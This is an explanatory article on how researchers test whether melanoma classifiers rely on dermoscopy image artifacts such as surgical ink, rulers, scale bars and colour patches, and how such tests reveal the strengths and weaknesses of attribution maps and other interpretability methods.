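# Skin-lesion artifact audits as a test of interpretability methods

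## Skin-lesion classifiers, image artifacts and the claims an audit can make

A skin-lesion artifact audit checks whether a program that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs relies on something in the photograph other than the patient's skin. Researchers have found some of these programs responding to ink that a doctor drew beside a mole, or to coloured patches lying next to one. Such cases can be used to test interpretability methods, the techniques people use to work out what a neural network bases its output on. For most networks, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so nobody can check whether the method got it right. The effect of an ink line is easier to check, because a researcher can photograph the same mole with and without it and compare the program's outputs.

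The photographs come from dermoscopy, in which a doctor examines the skin through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light. The doctor usually presses the dermatoscope against the skin, often with a film of gel or alcohol in between. The fluid makes the outer layers of skin more translucent, and the lens shows features that are hard or impossible to see with the naked eye (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2023). Much of the research is about distinguishing melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from a nevus, or ordinary mole.

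Most of this research uses images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs a public archive combining several collections and has held competitions with them. HAM10000, a large part of the archive, contains 10,015 images taken from 20 years of photographs at a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018, *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*). Pathologists confirmed the diagnosis for more than half of the lesions. The other diagnoses are based on follow-up visits, agreement between experts or microscopy of the living skin.

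### What a classifier takes in and puts out

A melanoma classifier is a neural network that takes one such image and returns a score. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, worked with a standard design. They shrink each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each, which makes 150,528 numbers. These pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer gives two raw scores, one for malignant (cancerous) and one for benign (harmless). The usual name for a raw score is a logit. If *m* and *b* are the two logits, the usual conversion to a probability is

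P(malignant) = e^*m* / (e^*m* + e^*b*)

and whoever uses the classifier picks a threshold above which a lesion counts as suspicious. The numbers that the layers pass to each other on the way are the network's activations. Some audit methods read those directly.

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of melanomas it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless lesions it does not flag. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a classifier approved as a medical device in the European market on 23 melanomas and 107 nevi. Its sensitivity was 95.7% (22 of 23) and its specificity was 84.1% (90 of 107). Both depend on the threshold, the score at which the classifier flags a lesion. A lower threshold catches more melanomas but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the receiver operating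 characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The classifier's AUC was 0.969. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, it can hide errors that appear at a fixed threshold. Surgical ink beside the same lesions raised the scores and lowered the specificity to 45.8%, but the AUC fell only to 0.922.

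Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these figures. *Skin cancer classification leveraging multi-directional compact convolutional neural network ensembles* lists 1,113 melanomas in HAM10000, so a program that labeled every image "not melanoma" would be right about 89% of the time. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* warns against relying on overall accuracy for this reason.

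Some published figures are impressive. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* lists a comparison in which a marketed classifier had about the same specificity as 64 dermatologists who judged from the dermoscopic image alone (68.8% against 69.5%) and a much higher sensitivity (96.2% against 77.1%). Such figures do not show how the classifier arrives at its answers. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, start from the warning that a classifier can achieve a high AUC for the wrong reasons.

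### The artifacts, and why they go with a diagnosis

An artifact is anything in the image that is not the patient's skin or lesion, or that comes from how someone took the picture. By convention, researchers also count body hair. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, checked 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from a teaching atlas by hand and recorded seven kinds of artifact: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. None of these is a sign of cancer, but they can predict it because the people who take the pictures handle some lesions differently from others.

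Ink is the clearest example. Doctors often mark a lesion before cutting it out, and they usually cut out lesions that look suspicious. Melanomas in a training set may therefore have more ink on them than harmless moles, which is how Winkler and colleagues explain their findings. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* raises a similar concern among melanomas, since doctors might outline the thick ones because they look more suspicious.

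Rulers plausibly get into the data by the same route, because a doctor has more reason to measure a lesion that looks worrying. The imaging equipment may also add them. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a bright measuring scale that recurs in the upper-right corner of HAM10000 images, and that fixed position looks more like the result of a camera setting than of a doctor's decision about a patient.

Dark corners appear because the lens is round and the photograph is rectangular. Zooming in or cropping removes them, but would cut off part of a large lesion, and dermatologists consider a lesion's size. As a result, dark corners were more common among melanomas when Pewton and colleagues sorted a balanced ISIC collection of melanomas and other lesions. They had to add 1,493 non-melanoma images with dark corners to match the 2,062 melanoma images that had them, which means the collection originally had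 569 non-melanoma images with dark corners.

Hair and gel have a looser connection to the diagnosis. Hair varies by body part, and so do some diagnoses. For example, actinic keratoses, which are scaly growths caused by sunlight, are more common on the face. Gel bubbles depend on the instrument and the fluid, so they can reveal which clinic took the picture, and clinics see different patients. The Vienna images in HAM10000 come from a referral centre for people at high risk of melanoma, while the Queensland images come from a primary care practice. Tschandl and colleagues excluded pictures in which bubbles obstructed the view, but deliberately kept hair because it reflects clinical practice.

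Coloured patches are the artifact most unevenly split between benign and malignant images. In the ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues retrieved, 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) had a patch, and none of the 2,506 malignant images did. They identify the patches as colour calibration charts, while Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), who used the same archive in *Interpretations are Useful*, call them band-aids. A single clinic could have produced this split if it put patches next to harmless moles and contributed no melanomas.

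In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) counted some of these artifacts in a much larger set, the 25,331 images of the 2019 ISIC competition, which include HAM10000. They found dark corners in 9,187 images (36%), ruler marks in 3,445 (14%) and ink in 621 (2.5%). Annotators outlined ink and dark corners by hand. For rulers, they corrected a neural network's draft outlines where necessary, so that count depends partly on what the network detected. The paper also provides outlines for hair, but no total. The counts aren't split by diagnosis, so we can't use them to tell whether an artifact predicts melanoma. Ink is rare in this set, but if most of those 621 images showed melanomas, a classifier could still learn to treat ink as a sign of melanoma.

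A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Shortcut learning occurs when a network comes to rely on such a feature. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels, and nothing in the procedure marks which pixels are skin, so a patch that appears only in benign images can reduce the error as well as any property of the mole. Nauta and colleagues point out that the reported accuracy is then too high, since it would drop if the patches were gone, and that the network may classify a melanoma next to a patch as benign.

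### Correlated, encoded, relied on

Three claims are easy to confuse: that rulers appear more often in images of melanoma, that the network encodes whether a ruler is present, and that the network uses the ruler to classify the lesion. Each claim needs its own evidence.

A correlation between an artifact and the label is a property of the dataset, so counting images is enough to establish it, without a network. In the images of Nauta and colleagues, about 20% of those without a patch are malignant, and none of those with a patch are.

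A network encodes an artifact, such as a ruler, if someone can tell from its activations alone whether the artifact was in the image. Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate network to detect each of seven artifacts, and on ISIC images these detectors reached AUCs from 0.85 for gel bubbles to 0.98 for rulers and patches. The artifacts are therefore easy to detect from the pixels. These results don't establish that a melanoma classifier, which learned a different task, also encodes the artifacts. Even if it does, its diagnosis may not depend on them.

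Reliance means that the prediction changes when the artifact changes and everything else stays fixed. If *x* is an image with a ruler, *x′* is the same image without it, and *f* gives the melanoma logit, then the reliance in that image is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*). Measuring it requires an intervention. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, explain why using a standard ranking of causal questions, which places interventions on a higher level than associations. They cite a theorem showing that data from the lower level almost never settle a question on the higher level.

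An invented example shows how a ruler can correlate with melanoma and be encoded by a network that doesn't rely on it. A hospital has 1,000 images, 200 of melanomas and 800 of nevi. Its doctors laid a ruler beside 120 of the melanomas and 80 of the nevi. So 60% of the images with a ruler show a melanoma, against 10% of the images without one, which is a strong correlation. The hospital's network was first trained on everyday photographs, and one of its internal units still responds to evenly spaced tick marks. Anyone who reads that unit can tell whether a ruler is present, so the network encodes the ruler. But the weight from that unit to the melanoma logit is zero, because the shape and colour of the lesion were enough to fit the labels. Removing the ruler drops the unit to zero but changes neither the other units nor the logit, so the network doesn't rely on the ruler.

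Comparing average logits can suggest that a ruler affects a classifier's output when it doesn't. Suppose melanomas average a logit of +2 and nevi −2, with or without a ruler. If 60% of the images with a ruler show melanomas, but only 10% of those without one do, the two groups average +0.4 and −1.6. This difference of 2 logits comes entirely from the share of melanomas in each group.

Something similar could mislead people about the real patches. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports high accuracy on benign images with a patch. It suggests that these images, which are consistently at a lower scale, may be easier to classify even when the network does not use the patch. High accuracy on them is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the patch. Adding and removing patches, as Nauta and colleagues did, gives much better evidence.

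Penzel and Denzler stress that a classifier may rely on a property on average but not in a particular image, for instance because something else covers it. Reliance can also outlast the correlation that produced it. In a clinic where doctors measure every lesion, the presence of a ruler doesn't help predict the diagnosis, but a network that learned elsewhere to rely on rulers will continue to do so.

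### Finding a reliance and confirming one

An auditor can try to confirm that a classifier uses a known artifact, or try to find one that nobody has listed. Nauta and colleagues started with a known artifact. They knew that the patches appeared only in benign images, and asked how much the classifier used them. To find an unlisted artifact, the auditor has to use the model's behaviour or internals to identify a candidate, and then confirm it.

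A test that confirms suspected artifacts can only cover the ones someone has thought to list. Bissoto and colleagues found only modest correlations between their seven artifacts and malignancy, although earlier work had shown that networks could classify images well above chance with the lesion blacked out. A network may combine many weak cues, but they thought it more likely that the cues are hard for people to find at all, such as subtle differences in equipment or procedure, which a checklist of visible artifacts would miss.

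A search that doesn't start from a list of suspected artifacts might catch the ones a list omits, but finding nothing is weak evidence that the classifier uses none. Penzel and Denzler note that exploratory methods have difficulty establishing that a network does *not* use a property. A method that is good at confirming a suspected artifact may also be nearly useless for finding an unsuspected one, so a reported success is evidence only about the task the researchers tested.

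Skin images suit this kind of testing for practical reasons. People can see and label the artifacts, and some are removable, so a doctor can photograph the same lesion with and without them. Dermatologists can judge whether a feature found by an audit is a medical sign. Auditors can also check their findings on datasets from other clinics, such as PH2 and Derm7pt. The teaching atlas that Bissoto and colleagues annotated contains no coloured patches, so a classifier that relied on patches in ISIC can't use them there. However, a drop in performance on another dataset can reflect differences in patients and cameras as well as the loss of any shortcuts. For example, one classifier that Rahman and colleagues trained on Derm7pt had an AUC of 0.833 on that dataset and 0.673 on ISIC images.

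Researchers have tried three families of interpretability methods on these classifiers. Attribution maps score each pixel or region by its supposed contribution to the prediction. Concept tests search the network's activations for a pattern that represents something a person can name, such as a ruler, and some estimate whether strengthening that pattern would raise a class's score. Counterfactual methods alter the photograph to change either the classifier's output or one chosen feature, and a person or program then compares the versions.

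## Showing reliance by changing the image or the training data

Researchers can measure a classifier's reliance on an artifact by changing individual photographs, for instance by drawing ink beside a mole. They can also add an artifact to the training images of one diagnosis and train a new network on the altered set. Both approaches need only the network's outputs, so the results don't depend on any explanation method and researchers can use them to check one.

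For a set of *n* lesions, the effect of an artifact is the mean difference in the melanoma logit *f* between the images with it and those without it:

effect = (1/*n*) × Σ [*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *f*(*x′*ᵢ)]

Here *x*ᵢ is lesion *i* with the artifact and *x′*ᵢ is the same lesion without it. Both sets of images show the same lesions, so the share of melanomas is the same in each.

Suppose three nevi have logits of −3, −1 and −0.5, and ink adds 1.5 to each. If a clinic flags every lesion above 0, the ink causes two false alarms, because the nevi at −1 and −0.5 move to +0.5 and +1. The nevus at −3 moves to −1.5 and stays below the threshold. The number of changed diagnoses therefore depends on both the size of the ink's effect and how close the lesions were to the threshold.

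The mean can also be misleading. If ink raised the logit by 2 in half of the images and lowered it by 2 in the other half, the mean effect would be zero even though every output depended on the ink. It helps to look at the individual differences as well.

### Ink and scale bars

The ink study, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, is the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers photographed each lesion with and without a mark in gentian violet, a dye surgeons use to draw on skin, and made a third set of images by cropping the marks out by hand. They ran all three sets through a network already trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

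Specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, which means the network wrongly flagged 58 of the 107 nevi (harmless moles), up from 17.

| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Nevi flagged by mistake (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The result for melanomas is much less informative because the network flagged 22 of the 23 without ink, which left only one for the ink to affect.

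The cropped images had only 3 false alarms, far fewer than the images that never had ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the frame, and either change could have helped the network. The images that never had ink are therefore a better comparison for the marked images. Someone who used the cropped images instead would attribute 55 extra false alarms to the ink, which is 14 too many.

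Even two photographs of the same mole are an imperfect comparison, since they can differ in pressure, angle and focus. These accidental differences should raise some scores and lower others, so they are unlikely to explain the 41 extra false alarms.

In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, leaving everything outside the bar unchanged. This gave them six sets of images with a bar and one without. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images.

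Without a bar, specificity was 87.9%, or 13 false alarms. Four of the six bars lowered it to between 43.9% and 0%, or 60 to 107 false alarms. With the worst bar, the network flagged every nevus. Sensitivity never rose above 95.7% with any bar, so the network still missed at least one melanoma.

Only two bars lowered the AUC significantly, to 0.848 and 0.520. So at least two of the bars that sharply lowered the specificity had no clear effect on the ranking. We'd expect this if a bar added a similar amount to every score, because the lesions would keep their order while many nevi crossed the threshold. By contrast, with the bar that lowered the AUC to 0.520, the network could barely tell melanomas from nevi.

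The other two bars did not significantly lower the specificity. An auditor who tested only those two might have concluded that the network ignores scale bars. A result for one manufacturer's bar may not apply to another's, and the same is probably true of different ink colours or kinds of ruler.

FotoFinder's product page for *Moleanalyzer pro* advertises a heatmap that colours the areas contributing most to the score, and suggests that this can help users see whether artifacts influenced the score. The scale-bar images would be a good test of this, since Winkler and colleagues measured how each bar affected the diagnoses.

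### Edits that change more than the artifact

Ink and scale bars mostly caused false alarms, but coloured patches can lead a network to miss a melanoma. Nauta and colleagues trained a classifier on data in which only benign images had patches. They inserted patches into images that had none and removed existing ones by inpainting, or filling the area with plausible skin. According to Pewton and colleagues' summary of the results, the classifier based its benign predictions partly on the patches, and inserting them into malignant images led to significantly more misdiagnoses.

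Removing a patch and inserting one test slightly different things. Removing a patch from a benign image tests whether the network's benign classification depended on it. The classification may stay the same if the lesion itself looks harmless enough. Inserting a patch into a malignant image tests whether it outweighs the visible signs of cancer. No training image combined a patch with a malignant lesion, but a patient could easily have a melanoma next to a patch.

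Removing an artifact cleanly is also harder, because nobody knows what the skin under it looked like. Pewton and colleagues point out that inpainting may remove important features along with the artifact. If the model's output then changes, the cause could be the missing artifact, the missing features or the skin that inpainting filled in.

Pewton and colleagues trained a network from scratch on images without dark corners. They trained two more on the same images with artificial dark corners added, using hard-edged corners for one and blurred, more realistic corners for the other. All three networks had accuracies of 0.81 or 0.82 on validation images prepared in the same way as their own training images. They were also tested on 4,124 photographs with real dark corners, half showing melanomas and half other lesions. On these, the networks trained with artificial corners performed better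 than the one trained without them, mainly because their specificity was higher. Pewton and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to ignore the corners rather than treat them as a sign of melanoma.

The network trained on clean images can't have learned to associate dark corners with melanoma, because its training images had none. Perhaps it processed them as part of a large, dark lesion. Bissoto and colleagues saw something similar when they ranked images by how alike they were in a network's internal features. That network seemed to respond to oval outlines, whether they came from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a big lesion.

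If changing an artifact in an image changes the output, the network relies on the artifact, but it has not necessarily learned a shortcut. The output may have changed because the artifact was rare or absent in the training data. Fixing a shortcut requires breaking a correlation in the training data, while fixing the network's response to an unfamiliar artifact requires more examples of it. To tell which problem it is, an auditor needs to know what was in the training data or train another network.

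Image generators offer a more flexible way to edit. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. Researchers can train one to follow instructions about what the image should contain. Rahman and colleagues built one with seven controls, each for a medical feature such as pigmentation. To test a control, they moved it from 0 to 1 while keeping the starting noise, the target colour and the other six controls fixed. They count the resulting change in a classifier's output as the effect of an intervention only if the control changes the intended feature and little else.

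Their controls often failed this condition. Turning up the pigmentation control raised a separate network's pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations, but it raised the score for blue-whitish veil, a hazy area over the lesion, by 7.2. A melanoma classifier that responds to this edit may therefore be responding to the veil. For this reason, Rahman and colleagues describe each effect as the response to everything the control changes.

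Colour was also a problem. With ordinary starting noise, about 80% of the generated images had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real images. Correcting the noise reduced this to between 6.6% and 13.3%. These controls change medical features rather than artifacts, but generating a ruler could fail in the same ways, for example by slightly changing the skin tone. A bar pasted in by hand looks less natural, but it leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

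### Hiding the lesion

Researchers can also remove the lesion instead of changing the artifact, and test how well a network does with what remains. The table gives the AUCs of the networks that Bissoto and colleagues trained and tested on ISIC images with different parts missing. The middle column comes from an earlier experiment by the same group. For the last column, they replaced everything outside the lesion with the corresponding part of the average training image, so every image had the same background.

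| What hides the lesion | Real background | Background erased |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Black box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Black box over at least 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

With a black box covering at least 70% of the image, the AUC was still 0.711, well above chance. This does not establish that the network diagnoses melanoma from artifacts.

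Hiding a lesion doesn't hide everything about it, because a blacked-out lesion still has a shape and a bigger lesion needs a bigger box. With the background erased, a network given only the lesion's outline had an AUC of 0.727. Bissoto and colleagues also examined which images the networks treated as similar, and found that lesion size and position had become much more important in networks trained with boxes. Doctors do consider size, but Bissoto and colleagues note that these photographs aren't taken at a consistent scale.

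The background does seem to contribute something. Erasing it lowered the AUC by about 0.11 when the largest boxes covered the lesion and 0.10 when the ordinary ones did, compared with 0.05 when the lesion was visible. Some of this effect may come from artifacts. When Bissoto and colleagues covered 90% of each image, a network could still detect coloured patches with an AUC of 0.979 and rulers with an AUC of 0.881. But the background also includes ordinary skin, which may contain legitimate information about the patient.

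The other problem is that each network was trained and tested on the same kind of image. A network that never sees a lesion has to use whatever else is in the image. The results are therefore good evidence that the images contain clues to the diagnosis outside the lesion, but weak evidence that a normal classifier uses them, because it can see the lesion and may not need them.

### Changing what the training data teaches

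A training set can be arranged so that an artifact predicts the diagnosis more strongly than it normally does. Bissoto and colleagues built what they call trap sets by dividing real images so that the correlations between their seven artifacts and malignancy were strong in the training set and equally strong in the opposite direction in the test set. A network that learns to associate rulers with melanoma in training is then tested on images where rulers appear mostly beside harmless lesions.

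One of their networks had an AUC of 0.526 on the trap test, about the same as guessing. Another had 0.447, so it ranked harmless lesions above melanomas more often than the reverse. Yet the first network had an AUC of 0.785 on dermoscopic images from the teaching atlas, where the correlations had not been reversed. It had evidently learned something useful about lesions, but the reversed artifact correlations outweighed it on the trap test.

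Trap sets reveal reliance but don't isolate its source. All seven artifacts change together, so we can't attribute a low score to a particular one. Images with rulers may also come from particular clinics or cameras, so choosing them may also select for those differences. Erasing the background raised the second network's AUC from 0.447 to 0.624, but the first network's only from 0.526 to 0.558. Bissoto and colleagues point out that hair, bubbles and even rulers often lie on top of the lesion, where erasing the background doesn't remove them.

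Planting an artifact gives researchers more control. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) discarded the 795 training images from the 2019 ISIC competition that already showed a microscope lens. They split the rest into 19,622 images for training, 2,455 for validation and 2,459 for testing. They then inserted an artificial microscope lens into *k*% of the melanoma images and left images of other diagnoses unchanged. They trained one network for each value of *k* from 10 to 90 in steps of ten, and another on the clean images.

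To measure how much each network's accuracy depended on the lens, they tested it on images with and without the insertions:

Δacc = acc(network *k*, test images with the lens in *k*% of melanomas) − acc(network *k*, clean test images)

Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers within each diagnosis, averaged over the diagnoses. Δacc rose steadily with *k*, from 0.2 percentage points at *k* = 10% to 7.0 points at *k* = 90%.

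Melanoma is only one of nine diagnoses in the average, and only the melanoma images differ between the two tests. For the average to change by 7 points, the share of melanomas that the network gets right has to change by roughly 60 points. The largest possible change was 90 points, since 90% of the melanomas had the lens. At *k* = 10, the same calculation gives about 2 points out of a possible 10. So Δacc rose partly because more test images had the lens, and partly because the network became more likely to change its answer when the lens was there.

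Δacc can still understate reliance. If a network already classifies a melanoma correctly without the lens, adding the lens can raise the melanoma logit but can't improve accuracy. The mean difference in logits would include that increase.

The clean network provides a comparison. Rane and colleagues expect an accurate audit to give the lens no importance in this network, because a network that never saw the lens in training can't have learned to rely on it. This is reasonable for testing whether the network learned a shortcut, but the dark corners showed that a network may respond to something it has never seen. Δacc can't rule this out, because both terms in the formula are the same number for the clean network. A better check would be to insert the lens into the clean network's test images and see whether the network's logits change. If they do, a method that reports some importance for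 the lens isn't necessarily wrong.

### How far a planted artifact resembles a natural one

With a planted artifact, researchers know which images contain it and which diagnosis it predicts. They can produce any test image with and without it, and the comparison network has the same design and training images apart from the insertions. Researchers rarely have all of this with natural artifacts. But the network may not use a planted artifact, as the 0.2 points at *k* = 10 suggest. Researchers therefore have to measure the reliance before they use the network to judge an interpretability method. Otherwise they could penalize a method for missing a shortcut that the network hardly used.

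The network may learn other shortcuts besides the planted one. The images of Rane and colleagues still contained natural rulers, plasters and reflections, some of which were correlated with a diagnosis. If a method highlights a ruler as well as the planted lens, the network may actually be using the ruler.

Planted artifacts are probably easier to learn than most natural ones. In the images of Rane and colleagues, natural rulers had a correlation of 0.18 with melanoma, and a reddish colour had a correlation of 0.22 with nevi. When the artificial lens was in only 10% of the melanoma images, its correlation with melanoma was 0.30, and at 90% it was 0.94. The lens appeared only in melanoma images, so its presence was enough to identify a melanoma. The coloured patches are the closest natural equivalent, since they appeared only in benign images.

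A planted artifact may also be easier to detect than a real one. A program can paste in much the same shape every time, while real rulers differ in design, position and lighting. Such differences can make artifacts much harder to detect. Bissoto and colleagues trained artifact detectors on ISIC images, and the AUC for rulers was 0.982 on other ISIC images but 0.703 on the teaching atlas. For ink, it fell from 0.978 to 0.757.

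If a network relies on a planted artifact and an interpretability method fails to find it, that is strong evidence against the method. Finding the artifact is weaker evidence in the method's favor, because a strong correlation and an obvious mark may have made it easier to find. Rahman and colleagues add that planted artifacts can't show whether a method would recover the medical features that a classifier uses, which tend to occur together and are harder to separate.

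Researchers can also remove a correlation from the training data. Rane and colleagues did this with a network trained to identify binge drinkers from brain scans. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. They suspected that it was mostly recognising the person's sex, which was correlated with binge drinking in the data. When they retrained it on a subset without that correlation, the accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports their suspicion, but the subset was also smaller, which could account for some of the fall. Retraining also produces a different network, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the first one.

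### Testing on images from other clinics

All of these experiments require someone to choose what to change. Testing a classifier on images from another clinic doesn't, so it can reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. But many things differ between clinics, so a fall in performance doesn't identify the cause.

A network's performance can depend heavily on how a lesion is photographed. The teaching atlas has dermoscopic images and, for 839 of the same cases, ordinary clinical photographs. The trap-set network that had an AUC of 0.785 on the dermoscopic images had only 0.634 on the clinical photographs. The patients and diagnoses were nearly identical, so they can't explain much of the difference. The clinical photographs lack the magnification and lighting of a dermatoscope and also differ in scale, background and probably artifacts.

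A classifier can also do well on outside images while relying on something other than the lesion. When Bissoto and colleagues trained networks on ISIC images with a black box over at least 70% of the picture, the AUC was 0.711 on ISIC and 0.715 on the atlas. The atlas has no coloured patches, so they can't explain the result. The networks could have used lesion size, or a habit that doctors in both places share. For example, if both groups put a ruler beside suspicious moles, a network that relied on rulers might do well on both sets of images.

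The ruler and ink detectors performed poorly on the atlas, so a classifier that relies on the rulers in ISIC may also fail to recognise the ones in the atlas. Its AUC could then fall even though both datasets contain rulers and doctors use them in the same way. To find out whether rulers are responsible, an auditor would still have to remove rulers from the outside images and add others, preferably from both sources.

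## Attribution maps

An attribution map might suggest an artifact for an auditor to test. The map scores the pixels or regions of a photograph, and software usually displays the scores as a heatmap. If the area around a ruler is bright, the auditor has a reason to edit the ruler out and see whether the classifier's output changes. This kind of edit can establish that the classifier relies on an artifact.

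### Three ways to compute a map

A gradient map measures how much the logit *f* would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The program runs the image through the network to get the logit, then works backwards through the layers using the chain rule. Training does the same thing, but it calculates derivatives for the network's weights instead of for the pixels. The score of pixel *p* is

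G(*p*) = |∂*f* / ∂*x*ₚ|

where *x*ₚ is the pixel's value. The brightest pixels are the ones where a tiny change would move the logit most.

The pixels that a gradient map highlights aren't always the ones that matter to the diagnosis. Suppose a ruler's brightness can range from 0 to 1, and the melanoma logit rises by 0.4 for every 0.1 of brightness up to 0.5, then stays flat. If the ruler's brightness is 0.9, a small change in brightness doesn't affect the logit, so the gradient is zero and the ruler is dark on the map. But blacking out the ruler would lower the logit by 2.

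Integrated gradients handles this case better. It starts from a baseline image *z*, often completely black, and turns it into the photograph in small steps. It calculates the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

IG(*p*) = (*x*ₚ − *z*ₚ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*z* + α(*x* − *z*)) / ∂*x*ₚ] dα

Here α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photograph). In the ruler example, the slope is 4 until the brightness reaches 0.5 and zero from there to 0.9, so the average slope is about 2.22. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 2, which is the effect of blacking out the ruler. For a whole image, the scores add up to the difference between the photograph's logit and the baseline's.

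The choice of baseline can hide an artifact. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives a black pixel a score of zero, because *x*ₚ − *z*ₚ is zero. The method would therefore barely highlight dark corners, however much the network relied on them.

Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. It usually uses the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of coarse grids, often 7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel image. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives every grid a weight, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative totals to zero:

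C(*u*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*u*))

*A*ₖ(*u*) is the strength of pattern *k* in cell *u*, and *w*ₖ is the average of ∂*f*/∂*A*ₖ over all cells. The program then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. A bright region is supposed to contain patterns that raise the class score. With a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map can't separate a ruler's tick marks from the skin between them.

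### The ruler in HAM10000 images

*CAMEO* applied GradCAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, to a melanoma classifier trained on HAM10000 images. The maps were consistently bright on the ruler in the upper-right corner. The researchers wanted to outline the lesions automatically from the maps, so they set the scores to zero where the top 30% and right 40% of every image overlap, which is 12% of the map's area.

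According to the paper, the ruler is bright on the map because GradCAM++ responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges. But the paper's introduction lists rulers among the shortcuts that classifiers learn. So the ruler could be bright because the classifier uses it or because GradCAM++ highlights edges.

Grad-CAM++ could highlight a ruler that has no effect on the output, because it counts only positive gradients. Suppose two feature maps respond equally to tick marks, and one raises the melanoma logit by as much as the other lowers it. Their effects cancel in both the network and ordinary Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ ignores the negative gradient, so it still highlights the ruler.

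Other papers on skin lesions have interpreted similar maps in opposite ways. *Towards Explainable Skin Cancer Classification* (2025) found that Grad-CAM maps for a standard network spread into the background, and concluded that the network sometimes focused on artifacts or edges instead of the lesion. *Med-CAM* (2026) found that Grad-CAM maps on HAM10000 also spread into skin, hair and lighting artifacts, but treated this as a fault of Grad-CAM. The maps are compatible with both interpretations, and each interpretation suited its paper's proposal, since the first paper was proposing a better classifier and the second a better map.

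To find out which is right, researchers have to add and remove the ruler. If removing it lowers the melanoma logit, the classifier uses it. If pasting a ruler into other images brightens that corner of the map but leaves the logits unchanged, the map is responding to something the classifier doesn't use. Both could be partly true, for instance if the ruler has a small effect but is the brightest thing on the map.

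The scale-bar experiments of Winkler and colleagues make the first interpretation plausible, but they used a different network, so they can't show what the *CAMEO* classifier does. Which interpretation is correct doesn't matter for outlining lesions, because a ruler isn't part of a lesion. In an audit, however, zeroing that corner could delete the evidence of a shortcut.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

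The most thorough test of whether maps identify shortcuts is in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds from photographs. They planted an artifact in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. Among the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on those of children before puberty.

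They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. They took artifact-free images that a network had not assigned to the chosen class, added the artifact, and counted how many the network now assigned to that class. They classified a network as relying on the artifact if more than 85% of the images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every artifact.

The first type of explanation they tested was attribution maps. They used gradient maps, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of 50 noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers. They scored each map by its visual similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the artifact, where 1 means the two are identical. They describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate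 and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the scores for the hand X-rays.

| Method | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, normal network | Blur, network relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag in networks that relied on it, and only somewhat less in networks that didn't. With the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than those of networks that relied on it (0.71). An auditor who saw a bright tag would therefore have learned little about whether the network relied on it.

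A few of these false alarms may reflect real effects on the logits that were too small to change a prediction. But this can't explain much, because the two kinds of network produced very similar maps despite behaving very differently.

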